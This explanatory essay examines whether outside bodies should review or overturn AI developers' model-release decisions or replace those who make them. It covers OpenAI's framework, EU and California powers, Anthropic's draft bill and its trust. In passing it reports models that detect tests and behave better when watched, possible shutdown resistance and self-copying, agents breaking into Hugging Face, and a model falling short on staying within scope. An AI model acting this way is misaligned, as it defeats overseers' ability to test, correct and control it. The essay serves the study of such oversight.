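# Should Outsiders Overturn AI Developers' Release Decisions or Replace the People Who Make Them?

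## How a release decision is made and how outsiders can intervene

A release decision is a company's choice to make an artificial intelligence model available to outsiders, including to whom and with what safeguards. The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), make these decisions themselves and write most of the rules they apply. A developer's safety framework is its published rules linking what a model can do in tests to the safeguards it must have. A choice to adopt, change or drop such rules is a safety-policy decision. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that their recurring features include conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight.

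People who think this leaves too much to the companies disagree about the remedy. Some want an outside body that can examine a release decision and reverse it. Others want an outside body that can replace the people who decide. Still others would leave the decision to the company, make its directors answer for it, and have outsiders check on the directors. The effect of each remedy depends on how companies make release decisions, and OpenAI has published its own procedure in some detail.

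### From finished model to public release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out the procedure. It deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three areas of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical when it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High. One that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help is Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a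 High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

Before release, every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them, because it makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies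 by outside evaluators.

If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It matches each way the harm could happen to a safeguard, gives evidence of how well the safeguard works, and estimates the remaining risk. The advisory group then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, call for further testing, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower release, for instance to customers whose identity the company has verified. The group also considers what other developers' models already make possible. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival.

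This process ends in a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it.

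The board is the next level above the chief executive. It may reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can look into decisions and demand reports. The committee's authority over launches predates this text. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, and that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The procedure doesn't require the board's consent for a release, so if the board does nothing, the model goes out. The committee also gets much of its information about a model from the people whose decision it is checking.

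The framework is changing, but its division of roles seems to have stayed the same. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that month to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, refers readers to the older document for the details of who decides on deployment. In August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. In November, Stokel-Walker's (2026) *As Anthropic Goes Public* still described the same arrangement, in which the advisory group recommends and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate decides. The board, however, has changed. In October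 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation, and the safety committee now belongs to the foundation.

A model called Astra went through this procedure in the summer of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), preliminary tests in early August left OpenAI unable to rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, and it planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.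 The April 2025 framework had no detailed standard for such a model. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified one, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. So the company seems to have been settling the standard for Critical models and applying it to one of them in the same few weeks. The safeguards are also expensive, and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

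OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* presents this as the company's own choice. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within its scope may give up too easily when a task gets hard. Release decisions involve many judgments like this one, which people have to make because test scores don't settle them.

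Outsiders can find it hard to tell even who does the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Review, removal and board accountability

An overseer is any body outside the company's management that can review decisions or remove the people who make them, such as a regulator, court, trust or nonprofit parent. In a review, the overseer examines a particular decision and can approve, delay, reverse or attach conditions to it, while the person who made it keeps their job. In a removal, the overseer dismisses, disqualifies or declines to reappoint the person who decides, but past decisions stand. If a reviewer had objected to Astra, it could have ordered narrower access without removing the chief executive. An overseer with only the power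 of removal could have dismissed the chief executive, but the plan to release Astra would have stood until a successor changed it.

Under board accountability, the company keeps the release decision. Its directors answer for that decision through their legal duties, committees, audits and required disclosures. Outsiders judge whether the directors are doing their job and do not take a view on individual models.

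Several familiar arrangements resemble these but lack their force. One is advice. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports that developers have partnered with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for tests before deployment, and with the UK's AI Security Institute. A worrying result from such a body may well persuade a developer, but it amounts to review only if a rule makes the release depend on it. OpenAI's own advisory group is in the same position, except that the person it advises also appoints it.

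An audit checks whether a company did what it claims to have done and reports what it finds. In November 2026 OpenAI took a step in this direction by letting four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin what it calls embedded assessments of its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their makers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Publishing a finding can embarrass a company into changing course, but the finding alone does not stop a launch.

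Under liability law, a court orders a company to pay for harm its model has already caused. The prospect of paying may make the company more careful about its next release. But liability involves no review before release, and the model can stay on the market while the company pays.

A body that reviews models before release can keep dangerous ones from the public, but it also delays harmless ones. Review after release affects only the models that have raised concern, and it has better evidence, because real users find uses and abuses that testers missed. How much a later review can undo depends on how the model was released. If customers reach it through the company's own servers, the company can restrict it or switch it off within hours. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone may hold a copy and no order will bring them all back. Reversal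 after release also comes too late, almost by definition, when the harm is instantaneous or impossible to remedy, which is one of the five criteria OpenAI uses to choose the capabilities it tracks.

Reviews also differ in what they examine. In a merits review, the overseer judges whether the decision was right, such as whether Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack far enough. The reviewer needs expertise close to the developer's own and substitutes their judgment for the company's on a question where able people differ. In a process review, the overseer checks only whether the company made the decision properly, including whether it ran the tests, wrote both reports and heard its advisory group. This takes much less expertise and mainly requires access to documents, but the reviewer has to let a bad decision stand if the company followed the proper procedure.

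How much a process review can catch depends on how strict the developer's own rules are. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets leadership decide without the advisory group, so a reviewer who discovered that the chief executive had bypassed the group could not report that as a breach. The newer document gives a reviewer more to check. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might fail. A process reviewer can check that this justification exists and is coherent, but whether the risk really is acceptable is a question for a review of the merits.

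### How far outside is outside?

Some external bodies are more independent of the company than others. A court or a state agency is the most independent, because the company neither appoints nor pays its members, and it can compel the company to obey. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, which removes one source of bias, though Stokel-Walker notes that the founders helped choose the first trustees. The OpenAI Foundation is less independent. It owns 26% of the business it controls, and many of its directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that in their position it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict of interest. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the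 foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings only as a non-voting observer. Even an honest auditor depends on the company that hires and pays it, since the company can choose another the next year.

The people furthest from a company usually know least about its models. An overseer's distance from the company doesn't determine its power, however. The table lists the formal powers of the main overseers, and includes a company's own board, government testers and hired auditors for comparison. The entry for the European Commission is based on Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply.

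| Body | Can it block a release? | Can it remove a director? | Can it remove the chief executive? | What triggers the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | By injunction | Rarely | Rarely | A lawsuit over a legal breach |
| European Commission | Within the EU | No | No | Breach of the Act, or serious systemic risk |
| Government testers (CAISI, UK institute) | No | No | No | Agreement with the developer |
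| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only through directors | Four of seven | Only through directors | Trustees' decision |
| OpenAI Foundation | Through its safety committee | Yes, all | Through directors | Its board's decision |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | No | No | Its own safety judgment |
| A company's own board | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Its own judgment |
| Auditor the company hires | No | No | No | Contract |

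Power over models and power over personnel mostly belong to different bodies. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds, under a memorandum that the company signed with California's attorney general, but it cannot dismiss anyone. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of Anthropic's board but has no direct say over a model. It is uncertain who has the final say over a model at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such a decision to go to the board. Any of the powers in the table may go unused, because someone has to notice a problem and choose to act, usually against the wishes of the people running the company.

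If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra despite its test results, a reviewer would have had the model withdrawn but let the same chief executive decide about the next one. An overseer with the power to remove the chief executive would have asked what the release revealed about that person and whether their next decision was likely to be better. A defender of the board would answer that the directors could have stopped the model and dismissed the chief executive, and were better placed than any outsider to know which was needed. The three disagree about what went wrong, and therefore about whether to correct the decision or replace the person who made it.

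## The case for outside review of release decisions

The case for review starts from the harm a release can do, whoever approved it. It has four premises:

1. Some releases do harm that nobody can undo afterwards.
2. The developer gains from a release, while people outside the company bear much of the risk.
3. An outside reviewer can act before the harm happens.
4. A ruling on one decision disturbs the company less than dismissing the person who made it.

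If these hold, someone outside the company should be able to stop a release, and should do so by ruling on the release itself.

Experts commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned in June 2025 that AI could cause "irreversible harms" without proper safeguards, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments, concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and automated AI research because the company considers the potential harm severe and difficult to reverse. Court-awarded damages could compensate people who caught an engineered disease but would not contain it. Cyberattacks may raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity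 vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Switching off such a model would not stop an attacker from using vulnerabilities already found with it.

This premise applies to only some releases, and it still depends more on tests and forecasts than on experience. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists the industry's recent safety lapses and notes that none caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in destruction.

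The premise about incentives is easier to defend. A developer that releases early earns revenue and wins customers. If its model then helps someone attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its patients. Liability law shifts some of that loss to the developer, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and the victims first have to prove how the model contributed. Competition makes the problem worse. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief scientist as explaining that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A reviewer who holds every developer to the same rule removes that excuse, because a cautious company no longer loses ground to a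 reckless one. This argument supports review by a public authority, since a reviewer that a single company sets up for itself doesn't reduce the competitive pressure.

It is much less certain that a reviewer can act before the harm occurs. Before a release, most of the evidence comes from tests, and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that testing is getting harder because models increasingly detect when they are being studied. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which responding too early may entrench rules that don't work and delaying may leave society exposed. A reviewer faces the same dilemma with each model, because better evidence arrives only after release. If the harm really is irreversible, the reviewer should be willing to act on weaker evidence than a court would normally require.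 The main designs for outside review differ mostly in how far they allow this.

A ruling can also be narrower than a dismissal, and it leaves the people who know the model best in place. Published rulings guide other companies too. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that publishing decisions creates precedent and lets outsiders criticise the reasoning, whereas a dismissal gives the rest of the industry little guidance on what the next model has to satisfy. But some rulings are very disruptive. A long ban on a company's main product could harm it more than losing its chief executive, and even the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which lasted less than three weeks, cut customers off from one of Anthropic's most advanced models. A ruling is less disruptive than a dismissal when it imposes conditions or a short delay, but this is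 doubtful for anything longer.

Four designs show how review might work. Two are public powers that exist only on paper, one is a public power already in force, and one is a private body that has been making decisions for several years. In all four, the developer goes ahead without waiting for approval, and the reviewer steps in only if something prompts it to.

### The European Commission's powers

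The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, mainly through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

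An inquiry can start with a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or with an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The AI Office can then demand documents and information from the developer. If these don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and require access to the model and its source code, so it doesn't have to rely on what the developer has written.

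Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer has several chances to avoid this. The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue", and if the developer offers commitments that satisfy the Commission, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, although the Commission can shorten that period in an emergency. The developer can also challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it. The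 Act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish an evaluation.

This is merits review with a broad trigger, because nobody has to show that a disaster is imminent. The Commission could deal with a model whose dangers emerge slowly, such as one found after some months to give useful help with pathogens. The process is less suited to a danger that develops within days, because the model stays on the market during the document requests, the evaluation and the dialogue. An order to withdraw the model would also cover only the EU.

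### California's emergency orders

California's proposal is for emergencies. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order telling state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI laws, including a possible emergency shutoff. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The new recommendations, released on 18 November according to Random Lengths News, would require developers to have a verified shutdown plan and would also let the state order the shutdown.

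Officials would need "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans will lose control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The news organisation CalMatters reports that the company must also have refused to contain the system itself. Independent evaluators licensed by the state would provide much of the evidence. They would assess each large developer continuously and pass their findings to regulators unredacted. Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed under current law. The limit would be 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

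The order would take effect immediately and stay in force while a court considered it, though the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. For example, if autonomous agents built on one model were attacking hospital networks, and disabling the agents were enough to stop the attacks, the state would have to leave the ordinary chat service running. After every order, the California Office of Emergency Services would investigate the incident and update the state's safety guidance.

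An order is useful only if the company can carry it out. Under the plan, developers and their cloud providers would work out how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent evaluators would check whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Al Bayan notes that, according to the report, models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Such orders therefore work best on models that a cooperative developer could switch off without one.

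California has no such power yet. The recommendations aren't binding, and the legislature doesn't return until 7 December. The podcaster Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan but notes that a law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Wiblin also expects companies to challenge the law on free speech, due process and the state's reach beyond its borders. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

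California accounts for irreversible harm by letting officials issue an emergency order without waiting for a court. A mistaken order would deprive a model's users of some days of service, but a justified one may come too late if officials need a court's permission first. The words "imminent" and "compelling" nevertheless limit the power to cases where the danger is already visible. A regulator who merely thought that a developer's safeguards were too weak for a new model could not use an emergency order to delay the launch. California would instead rely on its proposed safety standards. On Wiblin's account, these would require developers to prove their own compliance, and a court could make that proof a condition of further development.

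### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In autumn 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal AI safety bill among members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays the account of Politico, which obtained the draft. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the US Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their most capable models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the outcome. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. Neither the department nor any other federal agency could suspend it on its own authority.

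The judge could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an even stricter reading by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the draft. On that reading, the department would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not have to defer to that explanation and would have to weigh the harm a suspension does to the developer.

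Anthropic had proposed something broader in June. Under its Advanced AI Framework, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

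The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. An optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The developer and the evaluator would then judge the risk, and the agency would mostly review the process. For example, it could establish that a developer gave its evaluator two days with a model when the work needed two months, without taking a position on virology. According to press descriptions of the draft bill, such a failure would not be a ground for blocking a model.

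Critics have concentrated on the thresholds. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that AI-powered fraud falls outside the listed risks. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that even the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, would not have met the thresholds. That argument may not hold, because the draft's test concerns the harm a model might do, and a judge could treat a break-in that cost far less than $1 billion as evidence that greater harm would follow. The department would still have to show that the greater harm was imminent, and that requirement may well be a bigger obstacle to using the power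 than the dollar figure.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds come from California law and don't relieve companies of liability, but conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Their origin is a weak defence, because California uses them to define the catastrophic risks that developers must manage and report on, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene. There is no obvious reason why the level of danger that justifies a report should also be the minimum for a suspension.

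Requiring a judge's consent is easier to defend. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has said that emergency shutdown is among the easiest powers for a president to turn against a company he dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026. Bullock calls Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes the FRONTIER Act as giving the government authority to halt the deployment of dangerous models.

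Supporters of the two American proposals disagree about whether to worry more about a model doing harm while a judge deliberates or an official using safety as a pretext. Cimino wants courts to act as quickly as they do in workplace safety emergencies. As thezvi points out, a court in such a case can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, so the comparison supports stopping the model first and arguing afterwards. Anthropic's June framework already contained a compromise, in which provisional measures take effect at once when harm is imminent and lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. This seems better than the draft bill at preventing irreversible harm, and it still leaves the final decision to a court.

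### Meta's Oversight Board

These public powers are too new, or too hypothetical, to have a record, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched an Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about what users may post. The Board, which has 21 members, chooses its cases from those referred by Meta or brought by users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals. It considers the post, Meta's explanation and submissions from the user and the public, and judges the decision by Meta's published rules and international human rights law. A standard case takes up to about 90 days, and urgent ones can go faster. Neither side can appeal, and the Board's charter requires Meta to carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

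By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos, who are both members. They say that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, but this is the Board's own count, and partial adoption could mean only a minor change. They give no total for reversals. In 2021, its first full year, the Board issued 20 decisions and overturned Meta's in 14 of them, according to its annual report. This 70% reversal rate shows that the Board was willing to rule against the company that funds it. It is little evidence of how often Meta gets things wrong, because the Board picks disputed and difficult cases. Meta does comply with the Board's decisions. For example, Meta restored a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned about scams after the Board overturned its removal, as a founding member of the Board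 recounts in Just Security.

A ruling on a post resembles a ruling on a model in some ways. In both cases, an outsider examines a particular decision by a powerful company, compares it with standards the company can't change at will, publishes reasons and binds the company to the result. The Just Security article contrasts this with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public. Yoshino and Lemos conclude that the principles for restraining private power carry over to AI even though the technical questions differ.

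However, reviewing a model release differs greatly from reviewing a post. Any Board member can read a post, but only specialised tests reveal a model's dangers. A late ruling on a post is still useful because Meta can restore or delete it. The Board can also pick a few instructive disputes and leave the rest, whereas a reviewer of frontier models must not skip the one dangerous release. Reversing a decision on a single post costs Meta almost nothing, so its compliance is weak evidence that a developer would obey a private body that told it to shelve a product worth billions.

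A model release also looks more like a policy than a post, because it affects every user at once and commits the company to a product and its safeguards. Meta agreed to be bound on individual posts but kept the final say on policy. If an AI company copied this arrangement, its board of outsiders might have binding power over the suspension of one customer's account, for example, but could only advise on the launch of a model. The founding member writing in Just Security recognises part of this problem, arguing that a body which responds only to individual cases after the harm is "structurally too slow for AI". To review releases, such a body would need access to unreleased models and a right, which the company couldn't revoke, to halt their release. Meta's experience shows that a company will accept binding rulings from outsiders when the stakes are low, but it gives no reason to expect the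 same when they are high. The case for outside review therefore has to rest mainly on powers backed by law.

### Shared blame, and reports written for the reviewer

Some people who want more accountability still distrust a reviewer with a veto, because they think the reviewer comes to share the blame. A reviewer that has let a model through has a reason to defend that judgment. If the model then does harm, the developer can point to the reviewer, and the reviewer may be slow to admit what it missed. The developer might also take less care beforehand because it expects the reviewer to catch its mistakes.

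Much of this depends on whether the reviewer has to approve a release or only has the power to stop one. A body that certifies every model is vouching for it, but the Commission, California's officials and a federal judge would not be, because under all three arrangements the developer releases on its own responsibility and can't treat official silence as permission. The law can reinforce that responsibility. Anthropic's framework recommends that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. Victims could then sue a developer even if it had passed every review, so it would still have a reason to be careful.

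That protects the developer's incentives better than it protects the reviewer's. People will still ask why an agency with unredacted findings and the power to act did nothing. An official who expects that question may block too much, because the public sees the victims of a dangerous model and rarely notices the people whom a delayed model would have helped. Narrow triggers and the right to go to court help limit excessive blocking. But an official who has already missed a danger will be tempted to play it down. California's plan partly addresses this with an investigation after each shutdown order, but that won't cover cases where officials should have ordered a shutdown and didn't. The state would do better to investigate every serious incident, and to give the job to someone other than the officials who could have ordered the shutdown.

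The other worry is that developers will learn which tests the reviewer cares about and which phrases reassure it, and that their reports will get more polished while their models get no safer. This is a real danger wherever the reviewer sees only what the developer submits. Thezvi points out that under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that evaluators are already under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

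Outside reviewers need evidence that the developer didn't write. The AI Office can run its own tests on a model. California's plan would give evaluators access to the people and information they need, and Anthropic's framework would let evaluators question the developer and publish their disagreements with its risk report. Compulsory incident reports also help, because a developer has less control over the account of an attack when the victims can give their own. None of this helps much if the model behaves better whenever it notices a test, because reviewers with direct access would then be misled in the same way as the developer.

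Writing for a reviewer is also useful because written justifications for accepting a risk, like those OpenAI has committed to produce, give others claims they can check later. Anthropic's framework sets a demanding standard for such documents. Outsiders should be able to follow most of the developer's reasoning from public information, and to reach a conclusion about the overall risk similar to the one they would reach if they knew everything the developer knows. A developer could still write a misleading report, but it would know that an evaluator with full access could compare the public version with the internal one and publish any differences.

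## The case for replacing the people who decide

A reviewer who orders one model off the market leaves the developer's many other choices in place. The company's staff decide which tests to run, what score counts as a warning, how long outside testers get with the model, how readily it should refuse requests, and which customers may use it with fewer restrictions. Outsiders never see most of these choices. Many also require technical judgment, such as how strictly OpenAI should hold GPT-6.1 Astra to its instructions when too much strictness makes the model give up on hard tasks. No outside body could redo all these decisions, and one that tried would end up running the company.

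The case for removal adds a second premise, that a few people make these decisions or set the terms on which others make them. OpenAI's leaders, for example, make its release decisions and appoint the group that advises on them. Staff below them learn how much risk their leaders will tolerate. If both premises are right, an overseer who chooses and dismisses the leaders influences every decision they make, including those the overseer never hears about.

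Part of that influence comes from selection, since a careful leader also takes care over choices that outsiders can't see. The rest comes from deterrence, because a leader who expects to lose the job over a reckless release may never attempt one. When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it expected the trust to give the company's leaders a reason to check future models for catastrophic risks "rather than prioritizing being the first to market".

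Removal also makes better use of limited information. Suppose a developer makes 300 safety choices in a year and an overseer has time to study ten. An overseer who can only overturn decisions can correct at most those ten, but one who can dismiss the chief executive can treat them as a sample. If the chief executive overruled the testers without a good reason in four of the ten, the other 290 look doubtful too. This only works if the sample is fair, and a developer that picks which decisions the overseer sees can make itself look more careful than it is.

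The argument also assumes that good or bad judgment is a personal trait that will persist. If a leader rushed a release because a rival had just launched a similar model, a successor will face the same rival. Few overseers would sack a chief executive over one weak safeguard, so a long series of small lapses might also bring no response. A supporter of removal can accept these objections and still prefer it for a company whose leaders have misjudged several releases, because replacing them once may be easier than correcting each mistake.

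### Anthropic's trust and its single share

Anthropic has built a removal power into its share structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a Nasdaq listing, describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Trading began on 19 November.

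| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | Company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

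The trust owns the only Class T share. This share lets the trustees elect and remove the "Class T directors", who hold a majority of the authorised seats on the board, but gives them no vote on other matters that go to stockholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats before the listing, and the trust could fill four. Reed Hastings (co-founder of Netflix), Chris Liddell (a former White House official) and Vas Narasimhan (chief executive of the drug company Novartis) held three of these, and the fourth was vacant. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors holding preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi.

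The listing gave the founders control of the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Their company, Founder LLC, owns the single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of those directors. That percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. The seven founders, including Dario Amodei, have one vote each on how to use the share, so Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* calculates that any four of them can control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus.

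The founders' power can expire. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust keeps its own share, and ordinary stockholders elect the other directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. That would slow any investor trying to take over the seats the trust doesn't control.

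The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means that they manage it for a stated purpose rather than for beneficiaries. That purpose, which is also the company's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before making appointments.

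Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. Only one of them still serves, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who is the chair. Another, Paul Christiano, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports another appointment in October, days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

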